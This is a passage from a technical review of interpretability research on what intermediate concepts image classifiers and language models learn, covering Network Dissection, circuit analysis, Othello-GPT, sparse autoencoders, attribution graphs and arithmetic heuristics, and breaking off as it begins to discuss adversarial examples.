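The standard account of what each layer of an image classifier detects comes largely from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013). They took the images that activated a unit most strongly and traced the activation back through the layers to the pixels responsible. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in various poses. The network had learned all of these features in training, and they seemed to track real properties of images. But people had interpreted the visualizations by eye, and the visualizations did not show how the rest of the network used each feature.

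In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested whether features learned from one set of classes are useful for another. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers worked about as well as layers trained on the new classes. Later layers transferred less well, but still much better than frozen layers with random weights, so the benefit came from training and not just from the network's design.

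The experiment shows that whole layers can be reused, but it does not identify any particular concept in them. Räz notes that freezing only some of the consecutive middle layers in the experiment led to worse performance than freezing all of them, which is indirect evidence that features are spread over neighbouring layers. If they are, a search confined to one layer could find only part of a feature.

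### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. To score a unit, their method does the following:

1. It runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activation at every position.
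2. It sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold.
4. It compares the marked area M with the area L that people labelled with a concept, such as "wheel".

The score is the area in both M and L divided by the area in at least one of them, with both areas added up over the images:

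IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A score of 1 means that the areas coincide, and Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, which often makes high scores impossible. If wheels cover 5% of the total area, a unit active only on wheels would score 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. To reach 0.04, about 42% of a unit's active area must lie on wheels, compared with 5% by chance.

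Bau and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. Detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The researchers also asked people to judge the labels for units that had a clear human interpretation. In the fifth layer, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

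Training produced the detectors, so they pass the first test for an intermediate concept. Their scores are evidence that they also pass the fourth, which is tracking a recurring property. But a high score does not show that the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020) by switching off units in a network trained to recognise scenes. In a late layer with 512 units, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced the network's accuracy on that scene to nearly chance level. Accuracy stayed high when they removed the other 492 instead. Units that mattered for many scenes also tended to match a labelled concept more closely.

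One concept the network learned was "aeroplane", which Räz explains it acquired while learning to classify airfields and hangars. This is close to what the learned-parts account predicts, because the network was not trained to detect aeroplanes and the feature helped it identify more than one class.

Earlier experiments seemed to show that units devoted to particular classes mattered little, because removing them had little effect on overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to the unit's importance for individual classes. Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a class, because a network that could no longer recognise one of 365 equally common classes would lose less than 0.3 percentage points. However, importance for a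 single class is weaker evidence that a unit detects a reusable part, since a unit that recognised the whole class would also be important for that class.

### Random directions and the risk of reading in meaning

The activations of a layer with 256 units form a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples, asked whether these axes are special. If φ(x) is the list of activations for an image x, they looked for the images that maximised

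φ(x) · v

where v was either the direction of a single unit or a random direction that mixed all the units together.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction in the activation space shared a loop at the lower left. Images for random directions looked as meaningful as those for single units. Szegedy and colleagues found the same in AlexNet and concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains most of the semantic information. If so, a researcher who names a unit "wheel detector" after looking at its top images has learned very little, because the top images for almost any direction could also suggest a name.

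Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014) that this argument and the claim it attacks have the same weakness: people are very good at finding themes in random collections. The notes cite a psychology experiment in which people connected a random list of words with the theme of motel service. Shalizi asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large random set of training images. Without that comparison, the similarity people see in the rows of digits might be due as much to the viewers as to the network. When Shalizi presented the objection to a reading group, the statistician Ryan Tibshirani suggested that the images for single units might still be more typical examples of their kind than those for random directions.

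Network Dissection later provided a suitable control by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the original units. The rotation loses no information, and a network whose next layer undid it would give the same answers. Yet the number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, with smaller drops for smaller rotations.

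This answers Shalizi's objection for that layer, because people had labelled the images before anyone measured the units, and the rotated layer had just as many labels to match by chance. It also contradicts the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions, at least by this measure. It does not show that the rotated layer has lost its concepts, since a wheel detector would still be present as a direction that no longer lined up with an axis.

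Many researchers therefore define a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, which may or may not coincide with a single unit. A few directions can be meaningful even if most are not. This definition makes features harder to find, because a layer has a limited number of units but infinitely many directions.

### How a network assembles a car detector

*Zoom In* (2020) provides the most detailed evidence that networks combine parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined individual units and the weights that connect them in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They call a group of connected features a circuit.

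Feature visualisation, one of their main tools, produces an image that shows what a chosen unit responds to. It starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase it. Everything in the image is there because it helped to activate the unit, whereas photographs that activate the unit might also share features that don't affect it. However, the procedure needs extra constraints to produce natural-looking images, and Räz warns that these constraints can introduce patterns of their own.

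Olah and colleagues ran several other tests on units that seemed to detect curves. The units responded to artificial curves in the expected orientations, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation took over. They also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked, and the result closely imitated the original.

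Researchers also found unexpected features, such as units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units seem to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

The car detector is in a layer called mixed4c, roughly in the middle of the network. Three units in the layer below respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels, respectively. Because the network is convolutional, a small grid of weights connects each of these units to the car detector, with one weight for each relative position. Windows excite the car detector when they are near the top of its field of view and inhibit it near the bottom. Wheels do the opposite. Car bodies excite it, especially near the bottom.

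A simplified version with invented weights shows what this arrangement does:

| Position | Windows | Body | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 |

An upright car has windows at the top and a body and wheels at the bottom, so its score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An upside-down car has wheels and a body at the top and windows at the bottom, so its score is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, which the unit's non-linear function turns into zero. A picture full of wheels scores −1 + 1 = 0. The unit therefore responds to how the parts are arranged, not just to their presence.

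This circuit is close to the example the learned-parts account has always used, and it does well on three of the four tests. Training produced the part detectors, they appear to track real parts of cars, and the network composes them into a further feature. The evidence is less complete on the fourth test, whether changing the feature changes the output. The weights show that silencing the wheel detector would lower the car detector's activation when wheels are in the right place, but not how much this would affect the final label, since other paths through the network might compensate. Olah and colleagues rebuilt a curve-detecting circuit by hand, but they report no experiment that switched off the wheel detector and measured the effect on the network's output.

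Reading the weights also involves some simplification. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step, and Olah and colleagues multiply the weights into and out of that step together, ignoring a non-linear function between them. They don't understand the role of many smaller weights, even for curve detectors.

In the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own unit. The network spreads it over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, an arrangement known as superposition. Another unit responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious property in common. So even this network, which has some of the clearest part detectors found so far, does not have a separate unit for each concept.

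### The same picture from orderly and disorderly networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance is a poor guide to how well a network is organised inside. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The pixels are the only inputs, so one image shows a network's entire behaviour. The activity of any hidden unit over all the pixels is also an image.

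The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images, each drawn by a small network, and let them choose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks' weights and connections. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

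In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides do not become symmetrical until the output layer, and many hidden units show irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing one weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that aren't meaningful.

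Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in different places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. On the four tests, the trained network fails mainly at reuse. It draws both eyes, but apparently without a shared feature for "eye".

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network was orderly along directions that do not line up with its units, as AlexNet's fifth layer was after the rotation. They looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once along random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the bred skull continued to change in meaningful ways.

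This example shows, as the XOR classifiers did on a smaller scale, that different constructions can produce identical behaviour. It also shows that gradient descent need not find reusable parts even when they would suit the task. But the trained network has little need for reusable parts in this experiment, because its training set contains every input it will ever receive and it can succeed by memorising the picture. An image classifier has to label photographs it has never seen, and the results on the Random Hierarchy Model show that reusable features can greatly reduce the number of examples this takes. Unlike the trained network, the bred one descended from networks that visitors to Picbreeder had selected over many generations, and the images those networks produced were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

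Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain, and they do not claim that every network trained by gradient descent has the problem. InceptionV1 was also trained by gradient descent, yet its car circuit is orderly. One reason may be that convolution makes a network use the same detectors at every position, whereas the skull network's design lets it learn the two eyes separately.

InceptionV1 has no built-in symmetry between left and right either. Olah and colleagues found that it has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and facing right, which mirror each other over three layers and inhibit each other before later units combine them. The design is sensible and its parts are recognisable, but the network learned much the same detector twice, which is the kind of duplication Kumar and colleagues describe. Real classifiers may therefore contain useful intermediate concepts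 but organise them wastefully. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) explores a possible remedy, which uses a second, learned measure of error to encourage regular internal representations during training.

### Interactions between parts of the input

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, look for concepts without examining the hidden layers. They divide an input into parts, cover different combinations of parts, and record how the network's score changes. If the score includes a bonus only when both the wheels and the windows are visible, they count "wheels and windows" as a concept.

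For a set S of parts in an input x, the size of the bonus is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(x_T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(x_T) is the score when only the parts in T are visible. Suppose a network's score for "car" is 0 with everything covered, 1 with only the wheels visible, 2 with only the windows visible, and 7 with both. The interaction is 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4. Adding the individual effects, 1 and 2, to this interaction gives back the full score of 7.

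The effects always add up to the network's score, whatever the network is like, so this alone is no evidence of concepts. Li and Zhang therefore set four further requirements and tested them on networks trained on tables, small images and 3D shapes:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| A few interactions explain each answer | About 20 to 80 per input had a noticeable effect |
| The same interactions recur across inputs | A list of 30 to 100 usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in a class |
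| Different networks learn the same ones | 50% to 95% overlap, compared with under 5% for random sets |
| Each one favours or opposes a class consistently | Usually over 80% of the time, where 50% is the minimum |

In all five motorbike examples that Li and Zhang show, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score. Such regularities weakened when they added noise to the inputs or gave some training examples the wrong labels. In another test, they coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. Networks trained on these images relied much less on combinations of parts, presumably because colour alone was enough.

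These results show that the networks' answers depend on stable combinations of inputs, but not how the networks compute those answers, because the formula uses only inputs and outputs. For XOR, with 0 standing for a covered input, the interaction between the two inputs is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The network with OR and AND units and the shallow classifier both have this interaction, and in the shallow classifier −2 is the weight on the product x₁x₂. A support vector machine that gave the same scores would also have the same interactions. The method therefore cannot establish that training created an internal feature for a combination or that the network reuses such a feature.

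The method also depends on how people divide up the input. In the motorbike example, the dataset already identified the wheels, seat and other parts, so the method could report a combination involving a wheel even if the network had not discovered wheels. Treating every pixel of a photograph as a separate part is impractical, because ten parts already have 1,024 possible combinations and each additional part doubles the number.

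Li and Zhang accept that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts of Different Complexities* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues, from the same research group, say that these interactions do not match human concepts. For example, a large ball is no harder for a person to recognise than a small one, but it involves an interaction among more pixels. They also found that interactions among many parts are much less stable when the input changes slightly.

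### Whether modern vision models have general concepts

Most of the classic studies used networks that are now more than a decade old. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) examined 46 vision models, including recent ones trained on captioned images. It tested whether a model represents the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres.

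For each kind of image, they paired pictures of two with the most similar pictures of three and subtracted one list of activations from the other. If the model has a direction for "one more than two", these differences should point roughly the same way. They measured this by the cosine of the angle between each difference and the average of the others, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also tested whether the average direction from one kind of image fitted another kind. The percentages below show how often the match was reliably better than for random pairs of images.

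| Change | Within one kind of image | Between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |

Nearly every model had a consistent direction for each change within one kind of image, but the direction often differed between kinds. In a model trained only on class labels, the direction for fingers had an average cosine of 0.59 with other pairs of finger images and no detectable relation to handwritten digits. In SigLIP, which learned from images and captions, the average cosine was 0.86 with other finger pairs and 0.30 with handwritten digits. Captions may help because the word "three" is the same whatever the picture shows. Among the 46 models, those with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to share directions between kinds.

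Many of these models therefore have something narrower than the concept "three". A direction that tracks three fingers but not the digit 3 is a real regularity, and it could serve as one of Boge's functional concept proxies, which work on some tasks and fail on others. It also resembles the fracturing that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which a model has separate features where one would be enough. However, the study measured directions only in each model's final layer, and a model could combine narrow features in a way that a search for a single shared direction would miss.

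Researchers have a mathematical reason to study changes such as "two to three" instead of looking for a vector that means "three". Suppose a model represents a red car by adding a vector for "red" to a vector for "car". Adding the same extra vector to every colour and subtracting it from every object would leave all the sums unchanged, so no set of images could determine which vector is "red". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that once the vectors for all combinations are known, the individual vectors can vary only by shifts of this kind. The difference between "red" and "blue" is the same under every such shift, so researchers can measure it even though neither vector has a unique value.

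## What has been found inside language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. It scores every token in its vocabulary, so it is a classifier with a very large number of labels, and the same question applies to it as to an image classifier. A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first work out that the state is Texas, or it may only have learned that "Austin" is likely after "capital" and "Dallas".

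Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which consist of ordinary hidden units, process the information at each position.

Looking for intermediate variables in a model of ordinary text is difficult because nobody has a complete list of what a sentence depends on. Board games are easier, since a program can calculate the position after every move.

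### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The records list only the squares where the players moved, so a reader would have to replay the game to find out which discs are black after 30 moves.

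The training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. Li and colleagues did not give the model the rules or any information that its 60 tokens stood for squares on a grid. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. When they removed from the training set every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

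They then looked for the board in the model's activations with probes, which are separate classifiers that take activations as input. They trained a probe for each square to tell whether it was empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares when they used the seventh layer's activations, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the model. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in every layer, partly because of the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes can find the board if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

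An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the board, but it does not show that the model uses this information. A high score in Network Dissection has the same limitation. A probe with a hidden layer may also do part of the calculation itself. To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues calculated a change to the activations that would make the probe output a different state for one square, and applied it in every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the board with that square changed. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 mistakes, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. Without the change to the activations, the average was 2.68.

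The edit therefore provides evidence that changing the feature changes the output, which the probe cannot do. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game can produce. With the edit, the model made an average of 0.06 mistakes in predicting which moves were legal, compared with 2.59 without it. No training game could have taught the model the legal moves on such a board, so it must have been combining information about individual squares.

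Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board layout and that the board features they learned were very similar across models.

### How sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs work

Li and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but researchers studying a model trained on general text first have to discover which features exist. Looking at single units is unreliable because many respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition.

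A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ + b

Each coefficient zⱼ comes from a weighted sum of the activations, with negative results replaced by zero. It measures how strongly the feature with direction dⱼ is present. Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constant b to minimise

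(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ)

The second term penalises large coefficients, so most of them are zero for any one input. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some versions instead limit how many features can be active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

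Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduce x exactly. The coefficients add to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the second. But the network may have stored two separate quantities, 3 and 4. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

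Researchers name a feature by reading passages of text that activate it, or by asking another language model to do so. The result is a list of features, which does not explain how the model uses them. For that, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They made each graph as follows:

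1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. This gave them a replacement model made of features instead of ordinary units.
2. They ran a prompt through the replacement model, using the original model's attention patterns. They also added error terms to make up for any differences between the two models' activations.
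3. They calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer.
4. They removed features that had little effect and grouped the remaining ones by meaning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside the original model and measured the effect on its output. They chose and named the groups before running these tests.

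### From Dallas to Austin

In the attribution graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote the answer "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" through a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

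When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the group of features for capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They also identified the features that represented California in a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". The swap shows that the later layers look up the capital of whichever state the middle layers represent.

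The Texas features do well on all four tests for an intermediate concept. The model learned the information they carry from training on text, the information tracks a fact about the world, the model combines it with "capital", and changing it changes the answer. The swap is more direct evidence of an effect on the output than there was for the car circuit in InceptionV1.

Lindsey and colleagues found wider reuse of features when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, but the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength.

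These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas case shows that a language model can compute an intermediate variable, but not how often it does.

### Interpretable features in random networks

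Features that are easy to name do not always come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the randomized models.

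To score the features, the researchers had another language model describe what activated each one and then use the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other passages. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar. In a control where every word entered the network as fresh random noise, the scores were close to chance.

One explanation is that the structure the autoencoder finds is already in the text. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "cat", which is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained networks, but not in those of the random networks. Training had therefore produced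 more abstract features, but the usual score could not detect the difference.

Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can also miss most of the features in the activations they are trained on. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

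They also compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with partly random ones on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, compared with 0.72. However, one of the partly random versions allowed each direction to move some distance from its starting point, so it could still learn something about the data.

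The last result means that a successful edit, like the one in the Dallas experiment, does not prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Another group of directions may contain the same information about the state. But the conclusion about Dallas requires only that the middle layers represent the state in some form and that the answer depends on it, and the swap is direct evidence of both. A random network could not pass the same test, because it cannot name any capitals.

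### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure that language models use to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once.

Researchers looked for the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic by replacing one component's activation with the activation it had on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if this made the original prompt's answer much less likely and the other prompt's answer more likely. In Llama3-8B, the components they selected accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 units per layer in the second half of the network were enough to produce the correct answers.

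Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to simple rules. One unit was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to numbers within a certain range. They call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

Three invented rules show how such a collection can give an exact answer to 226 − 68. Each adds one point to every number it supports:

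| Rule | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A number in the 220s minus a number from 65 to 69 gives 151 to 164 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 gets all three points. Without the first rule it would still win, two points to one, but without the second it would tie with 155. A real model has many overlapping rules, so removing one should spoil only some of the answers that depend on it. Nikankin and colleagues found this when they switched off all the units for one rule. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on prompts that did not fit. Switching off units from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more.

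The prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but their rules raised the score of the correct answer by less. A person who has learned to subtract column by column can use that method for every pair of numbers, whereas the model's accuracy on a pair depends on how well a particular set of rules happens to cover it.

The rules are still learned features. They track real properties of numbers, each contributes to many answers, and removing them changes the output. They are also far too few for the model to have simply stored each problem with its answer. Nikankin and colleagues traced most of the model's performance on addition to 3,200 units, while there are about 500,000 possible additions with numbers and answers up to 1,000.

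Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another calculates that its last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in very different texts. In one, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume was from 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

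Nikankin and colleagues looked only at arithmetic prompts, so they could not have found this kind of reuse. They also note that they chose the categories of rules themselves, and that a model might work differently if it splits numbers into separate digits.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict planets' positions also learns Newtonian mechanics. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate, including for systems it had never seen.

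Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model which had learned this law should be able to predict forces after very little further training. They gave it the true forces for 1% of the positions in our solar system and asked it to predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including one based on the cosine of a cosine, and none resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time for a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

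They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values measured. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems and depended on the models recognising an unlabelled quantity. It does not show that the models lacked the law, which appears in many texts.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that Vafa and colleagues' model failed because of how they presented the data. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions had nothing in common. Even after training, it had only a rough map of which positions were close together, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity.

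Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. They then varied how many past positions a model could use:

| Past positions | Linear probes for force | Linear probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

R² measures how well the probe's estimates match the true values, with 1 being a perfect match. With two positions, the model represented the force almost perfectly. With 100, it represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described it before Newton. The 100-position model also made better long-range predictions.

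The second model, which Liu and colleagues call a curve-fitter, also computes an intermediate variable, though not the one that explains gravity. The length of an ellipse is a real property of an orbit, and the model had to compute it from the positions. If the task is only to continue an orbit, training does not favor Newton's variables over Kepler's. The evidence for both kinds of variable is weaker than for Othello-GPT because it comes from probes. An experiment that edited the represented force and then checked the planet's predicted path would be more convincing. The orbits were also simpler than those Vafa and colleagues used.

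### Narrow rules as a third possibility

The arithmetic and orbit experiments do not fit neatly into either of the two original accounts. A network may learn features and reuse them, yet have no single variable or procedure that covers every case. This third possibility leads to different predictions:

| | Removing one internal piece | Learning a related task | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
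| Only a fitted boundary | harms answers in no particular order | little advantage over starting again | unreliable |
| Many narrow rules | harms the cases that the rule covers | an advantage where the same rules apply | correct where enough rules still apply |
| A general variable | harms every answer that depends on it | a large advantage | correct as long as the variable is |

Vafa and colleagues' experiments with Othello are a useful test because the models had appeared to have a general variable. They gave each board a random label, trained the models on 100 examples, and checked how the models labelled other sequences of moves. The models often gave different labels to sequences that led to the same board, and were more likely to give different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, the boards it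 drew contained errors but often had exactly the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the models recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal next.

That is a narrower achievement than the one described in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which treats Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the game's rules and the state of the board. The narrower achievement is still compatible with the results of Li and colleagues. Their error rate of 1.7% per square amounts to about one wrong square per board, and they tested only how their edits affected the model's predictions of legal moves. Random labels are also an unusually hard test, because knowing the state of each square gives little help in guessing a label assigned at random to the whole board.

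Vafa and colleagues' own results show that the earlier training clearly helps on more natural tasks. They trained a transformer to predict which colour had more discs on the board. It reached 75.4% accuracy when it started from random weights and 95.6% when it had first been trained on game records. If that first training had produced only a boundary between legal and illegal moves, it is hard to see why it would help so much with counting discs.

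Narrow rules and general variables can also exist in the same network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes OthelloGPT as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors concluded that the model computes with many separate heuristics. Both descriptions can be correct, because dozens of rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs, may determine whether a square is black, and later layers can use the result without depending on which rule produced it.

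The balance may change as models grow. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and counted how many features were active for both versions of a paragraph. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. Researchers would need to study the internal features of newer models to tell how far this trend continues, since even the 2026 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B and small transformers built for the purpose.

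## Adversarial examples and the patterns they exploit

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for anyone to notice could make a network give a completely different answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers soon cited them as evidence that networks do not learn concepts, although shallow classifiers have the same weakness. Later work showed that some attacks exploit patterns that help predict the label on ordinary images, while others exploit quirks of a single trained model.

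### The discovery and the Potemkin village

To attack a classifier f, Szegedy and colleagues chose an image x and a wrong label l, then looked for the smallest change r that makes f(x + r) = l. The exact answer is hard to find, so they minimised

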